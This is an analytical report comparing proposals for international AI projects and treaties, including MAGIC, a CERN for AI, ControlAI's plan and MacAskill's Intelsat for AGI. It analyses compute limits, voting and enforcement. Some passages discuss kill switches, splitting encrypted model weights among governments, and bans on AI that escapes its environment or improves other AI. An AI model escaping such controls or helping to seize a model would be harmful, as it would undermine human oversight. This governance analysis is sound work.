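### Who could use the models

The laboratory would release its models in different ways as they became more capable. The first two columns below come from the blueprint, and the third follows from how each form of access works.

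| Risk from the model | What users would get | What the laboratory could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Low enough for open release | The weights, free for anyone to build on | Nothing |
| Too high for open release | Weights licensed to qualified firms in exchange for research funding | The licence, but a firm that broke its contract could keep a copy |
| Extreme security concerns | Answers from a model that the laboratory runs itself | All further use |

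The laboratory would use the chips mainly for its own programmes and their partners, and would rent spare capacity to private companies. Juijn and colleagues propose sharing the income among members through something like a shareholding, designed to help smaller countries while still giving larger ones a reason to invest more.

Unlike many plans for international AI bodies, this one includes penalties for misconduct. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a temporary loss of voting rights, then restricted access to sensitive technology, and finally expulsion. Their examples of a serious breach are passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. They do not specify who would judge a case or what would count as proof. If members judged cases by weighted vote, the countries that had invested most would be the hardest to convict.

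The blueprint relies on a doubtful reading of CERN's withdrawal rules. The Centre for Future Generations writes that CERN's members commit to financing it for at least seven years. But the seven years in the CERN Convention began when the Convention took effect and ended in 1961. A state that joined today could give notice at once and leave at the end of the following financial year, unless the Council had set a minimum period for a particular programme.

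A member's withdrawal would matter more at an AI laboratory than at CERN, whose findings anyone can read. The departing country might take home trained staff, licensed weights and knowledge of how to build the next model. Leaving would not break any rule, so penalties for misconduct would not apply. The founders would need to require a longer commitment than CERN does, and some obligations that continue after a member leaves.

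### What the Commission has built instead

The Commission's existing programmes mostly provide computing power. Its AI Factories, run through EuroHPC, give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations values this access but thinks the factories fall well short of a CERN for AI. Spending on chips for a single factory is capped at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 GB200s, one-fortieth of what the Centre wants. The factories have no common research strategy, and the Centre does not think their governance suits very capable, autonomous systems.

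In February 2025 the Commission announced a larger plan, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, under a programme called InvestAI. Von der Leyen described the partnership as akin to a CERN for AI. Four gigafactories would contain about as many chips as the Centre's 200,000 superchips, but they would be separate facilities serving many customers, each with its own backers, whereas the Centre would be a single institution that decides what to train. The closest thing to a research body is RAISE, a network for the use of AI in science, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, enough to cover about four days of the Centre's budget.

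The duties are correspondingly light. A government that wants a factory on its territory has to help pay for it and follow the EU's rules on who may use it, but makes no new promise about the AI it develops elsewhere.

### Projects with more ambitious members

In 2026, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, widened the European question by asking what a frontier project of the middle powers would require. The middle powers are countries with money and researchers but no leading AI company, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and most of the EU.

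According to the Centre, AI chips last about four years on average, so the members would have to replace the most expensive equipment almost as soon as they had finished paying for it. Long training runs also need chips close together, so Juijn and colleagues allow at most five computing campuses and a single centre for the researchers. Most governments would therefore be paying for buildings and jobs in another country, and they would have to keep paying through changes of government and years when an American model was better.

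Once its own model was running, such a project would protect its members from an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. They would still depend on the United States as long as the best chips came from Nvidia, because Washington could block further sales or allow them only if the members guarded against resale. The members might then have to enforce rules for a government outside the consortium, a duty their own treaty had never mentioned.

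In an essay based on a lecture at Berkeley, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, proposes a "CERN for AI" in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop advanced AI securely, safely and in the global interest. It would be a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. His plan is much more radical than the European one because it would combine existing developers instead of adding another.

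Merging frontier AI projects into one laboratory would give guards and security engineers fewer places to protect, and developers that now cut corners for fear of losing to one another would be working on the same system. But these advantages last only if the participants stop competing. A company that lent the project some chips and kept its best team at home would learn from everyone else's work while still competing with them, as would a government with a secret military programme.

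A merger in Brundage's sense therefore needs a duty on members not to run rival projects, and it is the only plan considered here that does. CERN, the Centre's laboratory and the Commission's computing centres can all work while their members run such projects. A project of the middle powers could too, though it would probably suffer if its richest members split their money between it and rival projects. The duty would require some way to look for hidden training runs. It would also leave outsiders free to race ahead, which is why MAGIC, a stricter proposal for one multinational laboratory, would ban everyone else from frontier development.

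### Why a shared model is unlike shared physics

CERN shares even its equipment with outsiders. According to Tsesmelis, about 40 percent of the scientists using the Large Hadron Collider in 2017 came from non-member states. Member governments still fund CERN, and in return they get posts for their scientists, contracts for their companies and a say in which machine is built next. Their contributions are modest for a national budget.

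An AI laboratory could not safely assume the same goodwill from its members. CERN's members have little to gain by cheating, because a secret collider would not make a country a military power. CERN has never had to dissuade a government from something it badly wanted to do, and its penalties are designed for members that pay late.

An AI laboratory could have more leverage over its members than CERN does, since it could refuse to run its best model for a country that broke the rules. But to keep that option, it would have to give up much of what people admire in CERN. It could not publish its most important results, and it would have to vet its staff and choose its members partly by their alliances. It would also be drawn into security work, which CERN avoids under its Convention. Juijn and colleagues already list automated cyber defence and intelligence gathering among the programmes for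 their secure tier.

The blueprint's release policy also creates a timing problem. While the models are safe enough to publish, an expelled member loses almost nothing, because it can download them like anyone else. Expulsion becomes a serious threat only when the models are too dangerous to release. By then, the members will have spent years in an institution where breaking the rules had few consequences, and some may have learned enough to continue the work alone.

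Hosting one of the five campuses could also protect a member facing expulsion. The other members could revoke its accounts and its vote, but its government would still control access to the site and the power supply. It might hold 40,000 superchips that its partners had paid for. A founding treaty could reduce this danger by spreading the hardware so that no campus was indispensable, and by keeping copies of the weights out of the host's reach. CERN never needed such precautions, because a government that seized part of an accelerator would have very little use for it.

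## One permitted laboratory and a ban on all others

A joint laboratory cannot slow an AI race if its competitors remain free to build whatever they like. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would run the only laboratory in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Because a model's abilities may grow quickly during training, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis reject plans that test a system only once it exists. They want supervisors who can stop a run partway through, and they think this requires moving all such runs to one place.

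### How the monopoly would work

The ban would prohibit anyone outside the laboratory from using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model. A variant sets two limits. National regulators would monitor and audit any training run above the lower "Frontier Threshold", and any run above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default.

Each member would order the cloud companies on its territory to block runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, since these companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That may be true for developers that rent their chips, but Google, Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own and would have to report on themselves, as would a government with a secret cluster. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, with some loss of efficiency,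 and none of them would see the total.

Members would also verify each other's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting hardware inside data centres. To sustain the ban in the long run, they would track advanced chips, for example through a "chip directory", and impose export controls on the chips, their designs and the equipment that makes them. The controls would apply to non-signatories and to signatories that did not comply. In 2023 there were few developers to watch. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a leading model.

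A member of MAGIC would therefore have to restrain its own AI development, accept inspections and help enforce the ban, which is more than any fund or joint laboratory described so far would require.

The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would see only their own part of the work, and could go to prison for leaking it. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, and look for provably safe designs that match it. They would build anything stronger only after finding such a design. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

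### What members would receive

The first benefits would be scientific. The laboratory would build narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and use them to look for new medicines. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have the results once the laboratory had checked that they were safe to release. Economic gains would come later, if the laboratory managed to build general systems that people could control. These systems might automate much of today's paid work, and members would share the profits. Some versions add a "compute bank", which would let outsiders use the consortium's chips remotely while its operators monitored them.

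This schedule makes the offer less attractive because the duties begin as soon as the treaty takes effect, while the benefits depend on the success of a laboratory instructed to go slowly.

Most members would also get no frontier access. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that admitting everyone would endanger security, so they propose keeping participation in the ban broad while limiting who takes part in the most advanced research. The laboratory would choose staff for their expertise, after security checks, and represent as many countries as it could. It would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

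The paper suggests that countries left out of the research would still join, for the economic benefits and for a safer world. But a state would benefit from a safer world whether or not it joined, so safety alone gives it little reason to admit inspectors. Its other reasons to join would be a say in how AI develops, access to the early discoveries, and a share of profits that may never exist.

### No procedure for a breach

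MAGIC distributes its benefits among signatories, and a state that breaks the treaty is still a signatory. The only penalty Hausenloy and colleagues propose for breaking it is the loss of chips and chipmaking technology. They include no rule for withholding discoveries or profits.

The paper also names nobody to decide whether a breach has occurred. Governments would verify one another, so two of them could inspect the same data centre and reach opposite conclusions, with no council or court to settle the dispute. The paper mentions a monitoring agency, but its job would be to check that developers use the best safety techniques. An auditor like the IAEA appears only as a possible addition.

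Suppose a member's customs service lets 5,000 restricted chips through to a country outside the consortium. Before that member's chip supply is cut off, another member has to notice the lapse, the rest have to agree that it was neglect and not bad luck, and the countries that export chips have to stop selling to the offender. Stopping sales is itself an enforcement duty, and exporters have a reason to neglect it because they would lose revenue. In the meantime, the offender would keep the chips it already had and continue to receive the laboratory's discoveries.

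The penalty is also uneven, because it would hurt a country that imports all its chips much more than it would hurt the United States, whose companies design most of them.

Other treaty proposals separate these jobs. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. MAGIC could adopt a similar structure, but it would still need a rule that a member loses some of the benefits after a finding against it.

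Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether states would agree to the proposal. They imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home and then turning those bans into a treaty. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the Protocol restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members, has a fund to help poorer members pay for the change, and has a committee that hears cases of non-compliance. Manufacturers also had substitutes to sell, whereas a company that gave up frontier AI under MAGIC would have nothing comparable to sell.

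### The limit in numbers

A limit of 10^24 operations was already strict in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, twenty times the limit, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 (2025), five hundred times the limit. Smaller models exceed it too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can already download those two models, so a state that lost its benefits under MAGIC could still use them.

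Better algorithms make any fixed limit more permissive over time, so Hausenloy and colleagues would keep lowering it. Another early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), includes an article in which states acknowledge that the thresholds will have to come down.

Estimates of this progress are about a factor of three a year. The table shows what would happen if the consortium lowered the limit at that rate to keep the permitted capability at its 2023 level. It assumes chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, running at 40 percent of capacity.

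| Year | Limit on operations | Chips needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^24 | about 960 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^23 | about 110 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^22 | about 36 |
| 2028 | 4.1 × 10^21 | about 4 |

At first, members would have to watch a few dozen companies with large data centres, but by 2028 they would have to watch anyone with half a standard eight-chip server, including universities, hospitals and small firms. Each reduction would outlaw some work that had been legal the year before, and every member would have to change its rules at about the same time or become a haven for developers from the others. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected, but that would become harder to guarantee because a count of operations does not show whether a model is medical or general.

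Lowering the limit would not stop all progress either. Developers also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, and neither requires a large new training run.

### A ban on superintelligence for twenty years

Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaign group whose 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws requiring licences for large models and forbidding AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its environment. International institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, would follow, to keep the bans from collapsing under rivalry between states. The last phase would develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* follows the same sequence, with national measures first and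 a treaty once enough governments support it.

National regulators would enforce the rules at first. They could shut down a company's training run, permanently revoke its licence, prosecute individuals, or dissolve the company and auction its assets.

These powers are less useful against a government that wants its own developer to win, because that government can pressure its own regulator. Local officials may also protect a company without the national government's approval. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty would need inspectors equally independent of the people they inspected.

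*A Narrow Path* addresses defecting states only in its international phase, after countries have passed their own bans. A defector would most obviously lose its place in GUARD, but a government that believed it could build superintelligence alone might not mind. One reader of the paper suggested that GUARD sell shares and API subscriptions to win over the industry. This would also give member states income that they could lose by defecting.

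Another reader objected that a ban on AI improving other AI would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The plan's defenders replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. The reader pointed out that this category includes nearly every useful AI system today.

### International control of the chips

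The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAGIC, would put computing power itself under international control. States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), which would gather most frontier chips into a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing data centres. AI research above a certain limit could take place only there. Member governments would use the organisation's models for approved purposes, on chips it tracked. Their quotas would reflect population and need.

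Here access does depend on conduct. For a minor violation, such as misuse that got past the organisation's filters, a member would lose some access to the most advanced models. For a more serious one it would lose all the advanced models, and for the worst it would lose general computing power as well. Heavier penalties would need more votes. Refusing an inspection or doing AI work outside the supervised sites would count as a violation. The strategy's examples of violations do not include lax export controls, so a member that neglected to police smugglers might still keep its quota.

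A government with a data centre on its own soil could keep running the chips after losing its quota. If it did, a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could trigger remote off-switches. The low threshold is meant to stop a large bloc from shielding one of its members. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack the data centre alone. The organisation would build its data centres far from cities to limit casualties.

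The off-switch would probably discourage the most important countries from joining. In an organisation of 100 states, any 30 could shut down data centres in the United States, and the United States could not outvote them. The strategy relies on pressure to overcome this reluctance. France, Britain and other European states would warn that they regarded advanced AI built outside a cooperative framework as a threat to their survival. If warnings failed, they could turn to trade restrictions, then sabotage, and in the extreme case missile strikes. A country that joined under such pressure would have good reason to leave as soon as it felt able to defend itself. The strategy's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

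### A treaty with no laboratory at all

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, would ban the joint laboratory too. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, so an international project would be as dangerous as a private one. Their draft agreement of late 2025 has the same limit of 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22, which ten H100s could reach in about a month. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement.

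In return for restraint, the draft would let members keep using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the exchange more explicit. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate chips that might produce superintelligence if unsupervised. Membership would therefore preserve a right that most countries have today, but would not add new models or a share of profits. Other proposals are more generous and offer chips as a reward to states that pass an inspection.

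The draft also gives more detail than MAGIC on who would act against a defector. Under Article XI, the council could recommend sanctions and take a serious case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, so that route would work mainly against smaller states. Scher and colleagues also allow for visa bans and, as a last resort, direct disruption of a dangerous project.

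### Objections to a single laboratory

Whoever controlled the world's only frontier laboratory might become more powerful than any government. Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that a few companies already control the technology behind closed doors, and that a consortium would at least give other countries some influence. The Multi-Sovereign strategy has firmer safeguards, which would restrict the organisation's own use of advanced AI mostly to developing safe systems and defences, and let a large minority of members order a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing plans for emergencies, including an internal power grab.

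MAGIC's secrecy would make such safeguards harder to apply. A member government could not easily check on the directors if its scientists saw only fragments of the work and risked prison for describing them. A looser arrangement modeled on Intelsat, with shares and votes for members, would give up some of the monopoly to reduce this danger.

Research would probably also be slower. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. A network would have more sites to guard. They accept some delay for the sake of safety, but the delay would also postpone the discoveries and profits that are supposed to keep members loyal.

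If only one laboratory were permitted, thieves would know where to look. The usual answer is that one site is easier to defend than twenty. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the project is a poor example for a laboratory that has to keep secrets from governments, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, the rival from which the United States most wanted to hide them.

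Even the laboratory's safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. One approach to safety is to get the same performance from a smaller opaque model and make the rest of the system easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders could use the same methods to make the largest existing models much more capable. The laboratory would therefore have to withhold some of its best results from the members who had paid for them.

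The temptation to cheat is the hardest problem, because it grows as the ban succeeds. If every country stays near the capabilities of 2023, a country that cheats needs only a small advance to lead them all. In 2023, a hidden cluster of 960 chips would have needed about a month to reach the limit. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could produce in a month in 2028 a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2023, more than ten times GPT-4's total. Losing future chip deliveries would not deter a government that expected such a model to bring it military dominance.

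Supporters of a ban reply that large clusters are hard to hide. But a cluster of 960 chips is much easier to hide than the clusters that train today's leading models, and governments have concealed bigger projects. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with roughly 40,000 people. Western intelligence agencies learned its true scale only from defectors.

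Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. This might slow the algorithmic progress that makes hidden clusters more useful each year, but inspections would have to cover scientists' work as well as machines. MAGIC also reserves advanced research for its own laboratory, but enforces this only through limits on computing power. Researchers elsewhere could still test better methods on small models and publish them, and a government planning to cheat could read the results.

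## An allied AGI project with shares and a good-standing rule

Under MAGIC, governments would give up frontier AI, and most would get little in return until one new laboratory succeeds. A group of allies could make a more attractive offer by hiring companies that already lead the field, selling shares to governments, and paying dividends even to countries that merely stay out of the race. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out such a plan, including a draft treaty. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation, and also posted it online as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

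### How Intelsat tied votes to investment

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. It brought in partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

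In the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each signatory's votes equal its quota, the percentage of the cost that it agrees to pay. The negotiators based the first quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, according to Forethought. Later members could hold at most 17 percent between them, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. Forethought puts the resulting American minimum at 50.5 percent. (The two figures do not quite fit, since 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9. A starting quota of about 61 percent would give the stated minimum.)

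Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus 12.5 more. The allies could therefore block the United States on important matters but never outvote it. After a 60-day deadlock, certain decisions needed only 8.5 extra votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so the Europeans could not hold up a launch indefinitely. In practice the members settled most questions unanimously.

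For their money, members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of inventions from the joint contracts. A member that fell three months behind with its capital payments lost its rights under the agreement. If at least three more months passed, the committee could treat the member as having withdrawn, and it would still owe the money. These terms were much stricter than CERN's rule on unpaid dues.

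The allies had accepted American dominance partly because the interim agreement promised new terms later. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites and capped each governor's vote at 40 percent. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes those three had, so the other members could now overrule Washington if nearly all of them agreed.

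### What the allies would build

Nine countries would found Intelsat for AGI. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The plan leaves Taiwan, the home of TSMC, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China, the EU and very large companies could buy shares, and so could Taiwan, under the name "Chinese Taipei". MacAskill admits that this founding group is unjust to most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept a plan that gave it less control.

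The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It would own the resulting models and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is a lead large enough that the project could stop for months at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but thinks the extra control is worth it.

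The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The project would reserve 10 percent for all countries in good standing, splitting half of it equally and half in proportion to population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, with each sale helping to pay for the next training run.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The countries that receive the reserved 10 percent would pay nothing for it, so the investors would have to cover that part too. For a $1 trillion run, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and the later investors $256 billion.

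Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved the run and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Reaching it in 90 days would take roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of capacity, so the limit would not affect universities and small firms. The project could change it as algorithms improved.

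### Members, countries in good standing, and the rest

The draft treaty puts every country in one of three ranks.

| Rank | What the country receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Everything a non-member in good standing gets, plus profits in proportion to its investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips | Contribute money, goods or services; get approval for any run above the limit; keep the project's other rules |
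| Non-member in good standing | A fraction of the profits; paid API access to models the project opens to outsiders; trade in products developed by AI; a promise that AI will not be a means of violating its sovereignty; a fair share of newly valuable resources | Verifiably stay below the limit unless it has permission; refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members |
| Not in good standing | None of these benefits, and no AI-related trade | No duties under the treaty |

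Most countries cannot assemble 320,000 advanced chips, so they would qualify for good standing without changing their behavior. For them, the scheme works much like an unconditional fund, which also appeals to poor countries but does not influence what governments do.

The money would also do little to persuade the countries that could break the limit. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 190 countries with 8 billion people shared the reserved 10 percent, each country would get about $263 million from the half split equally and $6.25 per inhabitant from the half split by population. A country of 10 million people would receive about $326 million, or $33 per person. China would receive about $9 billion, which is little compensation for abandoning its most advanced AI work. China would probably care more about losing AI-related trade and the promise about its sovereignty.

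But the trade ban depends on help that the treaty does not require, because neither condition of good standing obliges a country to enforce the rules against others. For example, a trading hub outside the project could let freight companies forward restricted chips to a country that has lost its standing. The hub would keep its dividends and API access because it has trained no forbidden model and attacked nobody. It could also keep trading AI products with that country without losing its own standing.

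MacAskill wants other countries to promise not to supply chips to those not in good standing, and he lists such promises among the United States' reasons to join. But his draft doesn't make them a condition of receiving benefits. Members have slightly less freedom because they agree to follow the project's other rules, which could include export controls. For non-members, the treaty would need a third condition and a way to tell whether a customs service was negligent or underfunded.

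The draft also uses the word "verifiably" without creating inspectors or describing what evidence a country must provide. A government that never agreed to be inspected might therefore have to open a large data centre to foreigners or risk losing its good standing on suspicion.

### The voting arithmetic

Only countries would have votes, in proportion to their equity. With 52 percent, the United States would win every ordinary vote on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company, releasing model weights, judging whether a non-member is in good standing, enforcing the project's agreements, and amending the treaty.

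All the other shareholders combined would hold 48 percent, so no two-thirds vote could pass without US support. The members could not punish the United States for breaking the rules, and it could stop them from punishing a country it wanted to protect. The draft does not specify whether a non-member keeps its good standing until two-thirds vote to remove it or needs a two-thirds vote to obtain it, but the United States could block either vote.

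The allies' ability to restrain the United States depends on who buys the last 23 percent of the shares, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies buy *x* of those 23 percentage points, the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − *x*), which reaches two-thirds when *x* is 22.

| Points bought by companies | Points that carry votes | American share of the votes | Further points the United States needs for two-thirds |
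|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| 11.5 | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| 22 | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| 23 | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If countries buy all 23 points, the United States needs help to pass major decisions. The eight other founders' 15 points would bring it to 67, a third of a point more than it needs. If companies buy all 23, the United States can pass every major decision alone.

If unsold shares carry no votes, the bottom row also describes the project's first day. The United States would then hold 52 of 77 points and keep two-thirds of the votes until other countries had bought more than one point. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but it is unclear whether the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing carry votes. If they don't, the United States would start with 52 of 67 points, or nearly 78 percent, and other countries would have to buy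 more than 11 points to bring it below two-thirds.

MacAskill's main text includes a safeguard against this, but his draft treaty omits it. Under the safeguard, two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would also have to agree to a major decision. The United States would need the support of five other founders no matter who bought the shares, and any four founders could block a decision. Negotiators who worked from the draft alone would lose the allies' only dependable veto. They could also follow Intelsat and require a fixed number of votes in addition to the largest member's, a rule that company share purchases would not weaken.

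Day-to-day influence would be even less equal. A country would need more than 1 percent of the investment to get a seat on the board of governors. Eight founders would share 15 percentage points, so New Zealand, by far the smallest economy among them, might not get a seat.

### If the United States takes over the data centres

Forethought's history of Intelsat left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that gained a decisive strategic advantage. The 2026 plan would use hardware to try to enforce them. MacAskill worries most that the American government might wait until the project had built AGI and then seize the data centres.

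Half the project's computing power would therefore be in founding countries other than the United States. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

MacAskill suggests a technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing. One way to apply it is to encrypt the weights with a secret number *s*, the key, and hide that number in a curve:

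f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Someone picks the other coefficients at random, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve completely, so six founders can calculate its value at zero, which is the key. Five points fit a different curve for every possible key, so five founders together learn nothing about it. (In practice the calculation uses arithmetic with remainders, which makes this exact.)

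A government that stole the encrypted file would therefore need five partners to read it. The same rule would let six of the other eight founders unlock the model without the United States, and they could run it on the half of the computing power located on their own soil. This makes the division a real check on the United States, which therefore has a reason to refuse it.

Encryption protects a model better in storage than in use. The chips that run a model normally need its weights in readable form, so a government that seized a working data centre might copy them without anyone else's share of the key. Specialised hardware could make this harder, though the government would have the machines and plenty of time to work on them.

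Kill switches would have to work before a copy of the model left the building. After that, shutting down the project would not recover the model, and Washington could run it elsewhere because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A host planning a takeover could also send engineers to disconnect the switches first.

The switches work poorly against smaller breaches. If the United States let one favoured company exceed the training limit, an ally could only complain or halt a project in which it had invested billions, because it could not withdraw a benefit in proportion to the offence. Many of these allies also rely on American military protection, which would make them hesitate even over a serious breach. And if one leader's order were enough to trigger a shutdown, a hacker would need to break into only the least secure of nine governments.

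MacAskill thinks the United States might reject the kill switches altogether. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the United States would keep 52 of every 67 chips, about 78 percent, even if all its allies destroyed theirs. Losing the rest would slow a government that had seized the project but not stop it.

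### Why Washington might share control

Under the plan, the United States would have most of the control, and allies would share the cost. The plan would also attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate the world, and secure the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. MacAskill also lists threats: the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, other countries could close their markets to American AI, and a coalition could start a rival project, as European governments did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

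MacAskill acknowledges that many of these threats would be hard to believe today. He thinks they would become more credible if leaders expected AI to start improving itself so quickly that a country left behind could lose all its power. But he considers it more likely that American leaders will see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet. They would then care mainly about sharing costs, and would have less reason to accept kill switches.

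### An allied partnership without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a project that Washington would find easier to accept. His US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership would join the American government, leading companies and democratic allies, this time including Taiwan. He compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies paid to develop the F-35 warplane. That programme's three membership tiers reflect how much each country contributes, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

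The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on the members, funding, companies and sites, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partners build a cluster, train a frontier model as a pilot, and give participants access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat the process with newer chips and more money, deciding on each new step every one to two years.
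4. Private and national projects join. Belfield would not ban rivals, but manufacturers would sell the best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time.
5. The partnership offers adversaries such as China ways to verify what it is doing, without admitting them.

Governments would probably borrow their share of the money, and companies and large investors would add theirs. Belfield estimates that a training run of 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030. It would require tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

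Allied users could reach the finished model through a central API. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access there. Monitors would watch these licence holders for copying and dangerous modifications. The United States would still have the greatest access and would host the clusters, which its security agencies would protect.

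Belfield gives three reasons for the US to include its allies. Allies would share the cost, and they would contribute things the US lacks, such as Dutch and Taiwanese chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. A joint project would also be harder to misuse in secret, so an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. He ranks the partnership above both a private and a purely American project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements and are not based on measurements.

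The allies would have no formal vote. Belfield thinks the United States would inform and consult them but make the decisions itself, because it would not risk being outvoted. Their influence would come from the threat to leave, but he acknowledges that an alternative project without the United States would be a distant second best, particularly for East Asian countries that depend on American defence.

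The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for such an arrangement. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States denied them the bomb after the war. Forethought's proposed shares and divided model weights would at least give allies some protection against being shut out in the same way.

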